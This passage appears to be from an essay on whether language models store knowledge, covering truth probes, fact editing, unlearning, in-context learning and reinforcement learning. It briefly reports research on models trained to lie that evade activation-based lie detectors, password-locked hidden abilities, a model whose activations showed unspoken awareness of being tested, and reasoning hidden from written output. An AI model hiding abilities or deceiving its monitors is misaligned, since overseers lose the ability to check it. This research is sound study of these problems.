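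Steering can still mislead, since a strong enough push along a direction may change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction in ordinary operation. The effect also depends on what later layers do with the direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

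Removing a component can show that it is needed to produce a fact, but not that the fact is stored there. Cutting the belt that turns a player piano's roll would silence every tune, though the tunes are recorded on the roll. A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may take over the component's job.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones. They used 6,084 sentences, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six subjects. The probes did well when each was tested on a subject left out of its training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) got similar results with a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, and then tried sentences containing "not", which were almost entirely missing from the original lists.

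| Test sentences and training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, after training on other subjects | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, after the same training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on all the positive sentences and on negated sentences about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Adding "not" to a sentence swaps true and false, so a probe that completely ignored the word would be wrong wherever it had been right before, and would score about 18%. The probes scored between these two figures, except those in the last row, which had trained on the positive version of every test sentence and still did only slightly better than guessing.

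A probe can go wrong in this way when two quantities match on all its training sentences. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. A probe might track either t or t × n. If no training sentence contains "not", n is always +1 and the two are identical. But "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so t is +1 while t × n is −1. In sentences like this one, t × n marks whether the city is in the country, which is information about geography but not the truth of the sentence.

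Early attempts to improve the probes used more varied training data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that training on statements together with their opposites helped, and that probes generalized better to new kinds of sentence in larger models. It also tested whether truth probes merely detect probable text. Probes trained on the probability of text did well where probability and truth were aligned, but worse than chance on some lists where they diverged. *Truth is Universal* (2024) separated a direction for truth (t) from one that tracks truth but reverses for negated statements (t × n), and its classifier labeled simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

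Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe tells true sentences from false ones depends on which layer it reads. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain sentences about cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the false sentence always ranked higher. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, but those from the middle layers did well.

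At layer 7, the direction for t × n accounted for about 38% of the variation in activations related to truth, and the direction for t for only about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t accounted for more. *Truth is Universal* had examined layer 12, about halfway through this change. One natural explanation is that the model first checks whether Paris goes with Australia and only later takes "not" into account. If so, the early probes correctly read an intermediate step, which researchers wrongly called truth.

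*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. That is consistent with the better results from larger models, although the researchers set a low threshold, counting any score above 0.5 as a success.

Probes trained on simpler sentences did less well on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues gave the model statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the lists of five, although both require the same kind of geographical knowledge. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. If the model used a single representation of truth for everything, that representation should not depend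 so much on the question. These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers did not compare the probes with the models' own answers.

A probe may also fail in the cases where people most want to use it. *Did You Lie?* tested lie detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. The detectors did better on more capable models when the models had been told to lie, but every detector that relied on activations did much worse on the models trained to lie. Training may have changed how those models represent the falsehood, or it may have removed the signs of lying that the probes had learned to detect.

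### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change it. In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list of numbers for each token separately. Each part adds its result to the list:

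h_new = h_old + attention + MLP.

The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. They ran the noisy version again, but restored the original activations at one token and one layer to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. They called this procedure causal tracing.

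Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers had almost no effect, so those layers must normally work through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention did not have this effect.

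They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. To test this, they rewrote the weights of a single MLP. They treated its second half as a table W, which turns a "key" k that stands for a subject into a "value" v that carries what the model recalls about it, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they computed the tower's key k* and searched for a value v* that made the model predict "Rome". Their new table was

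W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, with uᵀk* = 1.

Multiplying this by k* gives v*, as intended. For any other subject with key k, the output changes by uᵀk times as much. If uᵀk were 0.02 for the Statue of Liberty and 0.3 for the Louvre (invented figures), the output for the statue would hardly change, but the output for the Louvre would change by 30% as much as the tower's. The researchers chose u to keep this interference small.

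They tested the method on thousands of false facts, using paraphrases and "neighbours", which are other subjects that share the original answer. The figures below are for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer beats old one in the edited wording | Same, in paraphrases | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
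| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing one MLP | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Davies's test for tacit knowledge is whether related answers have a common cause, and counting which answers change together after an edit comes close to applying it. The edit changed nearly all the answers about its subject and few of the answers about neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning one layer also changed the answers about neighbouring subjects, and limited fine-tuning left half of the answers to paraphrased questions unchanged.

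The standard for success in these scores is low, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Some later tests also gave the edited model the first words of the correct answer. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues required edited models to produce whole answers to ordinary questions, and the editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

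Some consequences do follow from an edit, as when the model edited to place the tower in Berlin mentioned the Brandenburg Gate. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post about the method's limitations, quotes a model edited to place the tower in Rome, which said it was "right across from St Peter's Basilica". After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text in which he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, although neither claim was part of the edit.

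Editing a fact in a model does not change all the answers that should change with it. Meng and colleagues found that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The method also looks up a subject by the key for its name, so the edit might not apply to another name for the same tower, which could have a different key. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that need two or more steps. The models could recall the new fact but usually failed to answer questions that depended on it.

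The one-way effect may come from how models learn as well as from how researchers edit them. In another 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would mention it when listing Rome's towers. The edited fact is more like an encyclopedia entry that readers can find under "Eiffel Tower" but not under "Rome".

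### Where a fact seems to be

Edits worked best in the middle layers, around the layers where causal tracing had its largest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts and found almost no relation, even though the averages matched. Knowing which layer the researchers had edited helped to predict whether an edit would succeed, but adding the tracing result for that fact hardly improved the prediction.

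This may be because layers add their results together. If layer 15 adds 3 units in favour of "Paris", and researchers edit layer 6 so that it adds 5 units in favour of "Rome", then in the simplest case the model will output "Rome", even though whatever produced "Paris" is unchanged. A successful edit may therefore outweigh the old fact without overwriting it.

An edit is therefore better evidence of how the network is organised than of where it stores a fact. It shows that the rest of the network will use a new pattern as information about a particular subject in many sentences. This is some evidence for inscription, since parts of the change correspond to parts of its content, with the key identifying the tower and the value specifying the city. But researchers wrote the new pattern in a format they chose. To show that the model had stored the original fact in the same format, they would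 need to find the original entry, remove it, and see the answer disappear without much damage to anything else.

### What researchers could read by the end of 2026

Newer tools read much more than a single property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The rebuilt activation is less accurate when the description leaves out too much, so training rewards informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this.

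Training does not directly reward a description for being readable or faithful. The copy that writes the description is a capable language model, so it might add plausible details that are not in the original activation. The researchers therefore checked their main cases by other methods. Like other ways of reading an activation, a description does not show whether the model acts on the information described.

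*I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a more ambitious claim from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, that the positive and negative sides of a neuron usually each have one main function. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggest that this is true of about 90% of sides. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some of the excitement about it went too far. A neuron with one main function would be easier to label, but a label such as "Paris" would not show whether the neuron stores facts about the city or just responds to its name.

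The largest interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

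The same statement reports progress in turning activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey adds that the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output reveals less of what it does. Researchers can thus already use interpretability to answer useful questions about particular activations, but they cannot yet use it to list what a model has stored.

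### Memories that natural cues no longer bring back

Experiments on forgetting offer another way to study storage. If a fact is still in a system that no longer gives the answer, then storing the fact can't be the same as being ready to give it. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from mice.

In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues altered cells in the hippocampus of mice, a part of the brain that memory depends on, so that cells active during a chosen period made a protein that let blue light switch them on later. They put the mice in a box and gave them mild shocks to the feet, which made the cells active during the shocks sensitive to light. They then gave some mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which brains need to strengthen connections between cells after learning.

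Untreated mice froze in fear when returned to the box the next day. The treated mice froze much less, as if they had forgotten. The researchers then put both groups in a different box and flashed light on the marked cells 20 times a second. Both groups froze about equally. The treated mice's marked cells had not developed the stronger connections that normally follow learning, but they were still preferentially connected to one another. The researchers suggested that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strength of the connections determines whether ordinary cues can retrieve it.

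Earlier experiments from the same laboratory make it unlikely that the light itself frightens mice. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues found that light caused little freezing if the marked cells had been active in a place where nothing bad had happened. The following year Ramirez and colleagues marked the cells that were active in a harmless box, then switched them on while giving the mice shocks in a second box. The mice later froze in the harmless box but not in an unfamiliar third one, so the cells must have carried something specific to the first box that had combined with the new experience of the shocks.

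The same light could bring back any memory, so it doesn't contain information about the box. But the experimenters also supplied the light-sensitive protein, which records which cells were active on the day of the shocks, and a mouse that had forgotten everything might still have that record. The record can't explain why switching on those cells causes fear. For that to happen, the treated mice must have kept some connection, formed or strengthened by the shocks, between the marked cells and the circuits that make a mouse freeze.

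In 2016 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues extended this work to seven-month-old mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease. These mice froze normally in the box an hour after the shocks but not a day later, although light on the marked cells still made them freeze. After the researchers strengthened the connections leading to those cells with faster flashes, 100 a second, the box itself made the mice freeze again, so an ordinary cue could now retrieve the memory. But freezing reveals little about what a mouse remembers. The connections may preserve a detailed memory of the box, or only a link between a pattern of activity and fear.

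### Retraining a model that has forgotten

Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to measure forgotten knowledge in people in the 1880s. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and timed himself as he learned them again:

savings = (first learning time − second learning time) / first learning time.

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists he had once memorized, he saved about a third of the original learning time after a day and about a fifth after a month. He had retained something of the lists, though he couldn't recite them. But he had to see each list again to relearn it, so the second lesson supplied all of the content, however much his memory helped.

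Experiments on language models can avoid this difficulty. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous or private information, a procedure called unlearning. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) asked whether unlearning removes the information or merely stops the model from giving it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. Learning the year of one event, for example, doesn't reveal the year of another.

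Retraining restored the model to 88% of its accuracy before unlearning, on facts that the retraining never mentioned. Correcting for guessing lowers that figure. If the model originally answered 80% of four-choice questions correctly, 88% of that is about 70%, but a model that knew nothing would still get 25%. Accuracy above chance would then be 55 points before unlearning and about 45 after retraining, so retraining would still have restored about 83% of it, most of what the model had seemed to forget. Retraining restored less when the researchers had taught the model the facts in a late stage of fine-tuning, so unlearning may work better on some kinds of knowledge than on others.

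In a 2024 study, Jakub Łucki and colleagues needed even less retraining. They took models trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge by one leading method and fine-tuned them on ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. Most of the hazardous abilities came back. Those examples can't have taught the models biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

Models that have undergone unlearning can be compared with models that never learned the material. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Models treated only with unlearning or similar methods were less than a tenth as resistant.

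Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding behaviour constant. They first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Even when the imitation was good, a little further training brought the unwanted abilities back. They then trained a network with random starting weights to copy the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The new network behaved much like the model it copied, but it was much harder to retrain in the unwanted abilities. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one has kept information that the other never received.

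### Whether a stored fact is only a disposition with a harder cue

A dispositionalist can accept all these results and still deny that they separate storage from disposition. On this view, the treated mice were still disposed to freeze, but only under blue light, and the retrained models were disposed all along to give the right dates after some fine-tuning. Kate's panic keeps her from writing "1603", but she is disposed to write it in a calmer room. The mice and the models may differ from her only in needing a more unusual cue.

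This reply stretches the idea of a disposition a long way. A network with random weights is also "disposed" to give the date of any event after enough training on history books, but nobody would say it already has the dates. Retraining also changes the system itself. Toughened glass is not fragile just because heating it and cooling it slowly would turn it back into ordinary glass.

The dispositionalist can exclude the random network by requiring that the cue supply none of the content. Suppose a model fails a test of 100 questions, each with four equally likely choices, and retraining it on other events restores the right answers. Picking each right answer takes 2 bits, so the model has produced 200 bits about events that were not in the retraining data. If nothing in the retraining could have supplied those bits, the weights must have held them when the model failed the test. The random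 network could produce them only after being trained on text about those events.

With that restriction, a dispositionalist can say that the model had a disposition with an unusual trigger, and a representationalist can say that it had stored facts it could not retrieve. Both would agree that the model had kept the information and that its ordinary answers had not revealed this. Relearning alone doesn't show what form the information took, because a separate entry for each date and a pattern spread over millions of weights could both survive unlearning.

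A further experiment could help separate these possibilities. After unlearning, researchers could edit what they take to be the hidden entry for one event, changing its date from 1603 to 1625 while the model still gives neither. They could then retrain the model on other events. If it then gave 1625 in every related answer and the other dates returned unchanged, the edited weights would have behaved like a stored entry even before any ordinary question could bring the date out. If it gave 1603, the original information must have survived somewhere else.

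## Whether a cue reveals knowledge or supplies it

In the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates supplies some of the boy's answers and draws out others, though sceptics say that he put the solution into the boy. When Socrates asks whether a figure three feet long and three feet wide has an area of three times three feet, the boy says "That is evident", which adds nothing to the question. But the boy also says "Nine" when asked how much three times three is, and the question did not contain that answer. He must have already known some multiplication, whatever he knew about diagonals.

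Chomsky's comparison of input with output suggests a general test, which is to ask how much of the answer's content the cue could have carried. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability until a password appeared in the prompt. The password contains no information about how to do the task, so it can only reveal the ability. Most cues are harder to classify because they can both reveal an ability and supply part of it.

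### Examples in a prompt

To get a model to sort film reviews, a user can put a few reviews in the prompt, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then add an unlabeled one. The model often labels it correctly, although its weights have not changed. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways it could do this. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify the task, then does it as it learned to in pretraining. In task learning, it works out a new rule from the examples.

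A model that only recognises the task makes no use of which label goes with which review. If x is the new review and y its label, then

p(y | x, labelled reviews) = p(y | x, the reviews, the labels),

where the right-hand side leaves out how the reviews and labels pair up. Researchers can therefore separate the two processes by changing the labels.

| Labels in the prompt | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the rule from the examples |
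|---|---|---|
| Correct | It sorts well | It sorts well |
| Random | It still sorts well | It finds no rule |
| Swapped, with "positive" on the bad reviews | It gives the usual labels, which now count as wrong | It gives the swapped labels |
| Arbitrary, such as "0" and "1" | It has to guess | It sorts well |

Pan and colleagues tested models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, using correct, random or arbitrary labels. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples hardly improved on this. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, and performance rose with model size and the number of examples. Two of the largest models needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary labels as with the correct words.

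The largest models were therefore using the pairs, but they may have learned very little from them. With two categories, learning that "1" means a good review and "0" a bad one takes one bit of information. The examples also have to show that the labels depend on the reviewer's opinion and not, say, on the review's length. The ability to tell praise from complaint still comes from pretraining. Pan and colleagues accept that the models may be matching the examples to concepts they already have, in which case task learning would be a more advanced kind of task recognition. Examples that followed a newly invented rule would be a harder test.

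Swapped labels put the two processes in conflict. A model that can sort 90% of reviews correctly will score only 10% on swapped labels if it ignores the pairs. Recent results differ on how well models learn swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot reverse the meanings of their labels. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including two with fewer than 1.5 billion weights, learned swapped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that when "yes" and "no" were swapped, models did badly with only prompt examples and much better after fine-tuning. These experiments used different models and tasks, so size alone probably doesn't determine whether a model can learn swapped labels. A failure is also ambiguous, since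 a model might detect the new rule but be unable to override the old meaning of the words.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two processes inside models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Each layer's attention is split into parallel units called heads. Some heads moved the activations towards the whole set of possible labels, and others turned them towards the correct label. Removing the two kinds of head had separable effects. This is good evidence of two mechanisms, but it doesn't show that either acquires new knowledge. A head that turns the activations towards "positive" may be relying on what the model learned about reviews in pretraining.

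The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more made worse use of examples in the prompt.

### How little fine-tuning needs to add

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could supply much more than a prompt can, but many researchers think it mostly brings out what the base model (the model after pretraining) could already do. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to make a base model good at following instructions. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which style of answer to give.

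Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task. If C(T) is the length of that program for task T, and C(T | θ) is its length when it can also use a model's weights θ, then

information in the model about T = C(T) − C(T | θ).

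Here the program is the cue, and it may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights.

A program of 4,358 bits, the length of a short paragraph, raised the score of Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such help, the base models in the experiment scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A paragraph is too short to teach arithmetic, English and problem-solving, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the weights. A comparison with untrained networks supports this. The researchers' best score with the smaller Olmo 3 7B was 67.6% after pretraining, but 1.1% with random weights.

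These figures are upper limits, since a shorter program might do as well. They also depend on the target score. Getting the best performance from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B took about 5 million bits, and SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion. So a few thousand bits can bring out a good deal of ability, but it is harder to call the remaining improvement superficial.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found less support for the hypothesis. Its researchers defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model could gain from adjusting only its output layer. This made the model's answers safer, but a gap remained on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, because other short programs get much higher scores. The gap therefore doesn't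 show that the missing ability was new.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning is meant to close. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold only 1,600 bits.

### Trying the same problem many times

Most of the recent dispute is about reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of what the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones. If this only makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, the base model, which hasn't had this training, should solve the same problems when given more tries.

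Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try. It fails a single try with probability 1 − p and fails all of k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it succeeds at least once, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model's chance of success on each try, p, is 1%, it will probably seem incapable when tested once. But its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%, which suggests that it has an ability it rarely uses.

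In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

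An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model solves each problem 5% of the time, while the trained version solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single try, the trained version's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 5%. In 256 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained version will solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, but can also make it lose some of them.

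They found a different result for distillation, where a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model solved many more problems than its base model, however many tries both had. This fits the general test, because a worked solution can carry a method that the learner lacks, whereas a reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information.

The formula doesn't distinguish a rare ability from luck. Someone who guesses blindly among four answers has a p of 1/4, and in 16 tries the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99%. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Their programming problems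 are also hard to solve by luck, because the code has to pass a series of tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion, counting a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped however many tries the model was given. The result depends on which problems researchers choose and how strictly they judge the reasoning.

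Allowing unlimited tries doesn't help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines what a model can do as everything it would solve at least once given unlimited tries. But a language model gives every token some probability above zero, unless the program that picks the tokens rules out the unlikely ones, so it would eventually write any answer of finite length. So would a network with random weights, though with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ tries to produce a particular answer of 20 tokens. If that counts as an ability, no training could ever add one, and Locke's complaint about innate capacities applies here too. The limit on tries has to be low enough for success to be informative, and no particular limit is obviously right.

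Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give another reason to distrust the comparison at high k. Training usually allows about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the single-try score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

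The total number of problems a model can solve can fall even as it starts solving new ones. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. A fair number became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successful attempt so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is some evidence that training added abilities, but 256 failures don't prove that an ability is absent, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

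### Evidence for new skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add something comes from experiments that control what the model learned earlier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply functions to strings of characters, one function at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that required applying several functions in sequence. The model learned to combine functions in ways it had not seen, and in longer sequences than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data token by token produced none of these results.

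In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up rules for rewriting strings and checked every step it wrote. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it received a reward only if it used the right format and ended with the right letter. On hard problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts, such as using the two rules above to turn "bae" directly into "a". Pretraining had included no such shortcuts.

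On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries, although its training had included only easier levels. It first got better at the ordinary steps, then began to find shortcuts and reuse them. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits.

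They also trained a copy of the small transformer to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation copies that step along with the rest. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures. The reward therefore helped to select which shortcuts the model kept, so it did more than bring out a finished skill.

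Reinforcement learning still needs an occasional success to reward. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The problems required two to four operations in a row, including both F and G. The results below are for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Problems solved on a single try, before | After |
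|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F and G separately, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| F alone, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% | 17.2% |

Knowing both operations perfectly was not enough, because the model never combined them successfully and so never earned a reward. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, had also failed every test problem in 64 tries, yet it improved to 47.6%. Its training records show that before reinforcement learning it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and these few successes seem to have given it enough reward to learn from.

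The model in the last row of the table had seen G only inside mixed problems. When Qu asked it to apply G alone, it always failed, although it had used G correctly in some complete solutions. Someone who tested it only on single operations would have concluded that it lacked the skill.

Qu thinks that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. This helps explain why other studies disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to chains of three to five problems if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it did nothing, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and use arrangements they had not seen in training.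 *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which credit for partial progress let models learn problems they had never solved. But partial credit also gives the model more information about what a solution looks like, so the cue supplies more of the content. The paper also found that some problems stay unlearned even though the model sometimes earns a reward on them.

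Evidence from inside a model is less decisive. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns in the activations, whose scores for involvement in reasoning were near zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. The paper concluded that training had built new reasoning behaviour. But a latent ability might also look inactive until something brings it out, as a password-locked skill would until someone typed the password.

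### Where the test fails

Few cases are as clear as the paragraph's worth of bits that unlocked school mathematics. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to make the general test more exact by measuring what a model absorbs from its training examples:

information absorbed = (total surprise at the n training answers) − n × (average surprise at new answers after training).

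The surprise at an answer with probability p is −log₂ p bits, and the training total uses the probability the model gave each answer just before training on it. If the answers are coin flips, the total is about 100 bits for 100 training answers and about the same for 100 new ones afterwards. The difference is zero, so memorising random answers doesn't count as learning. If the totals are instead 60 bits for the training answers and 10 bits for the new ones, the model has absorbed 50 bits that help it with new cases. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough.

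However, a short cue can supply what the learner lacked. Donoway and colleagues consider a learner who has many possible rules in mind. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them predicts "yes" in a certain case, then the answer "yes" rules out the other 1,023. It removes 10 bits of uncertainty, although it takes only one bit to write down. The learner could already apply the rule but did not know that it was the right one, so the answer revealed the first piece of knowledge and supplied the second. Similarly, if Kate can't choose between four dates for the queen's death, a friend who whispers "the third one" gives her all the information she lacked, even though it is only two bits.

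A more serious difficulty is that learners can work things out. Yuan and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games, started from scratch and came to beat human experts. The rules of Go fit on a page, and the result of a game shows only who won. AlphaZero's weights were random at the start, yet the general test would suggest that its skill was there all along, because most of it could not have come from any single cue. Millions of results can add up to a lot of information, and the program also did an enormous amount of computing to find out what followed from the rules.

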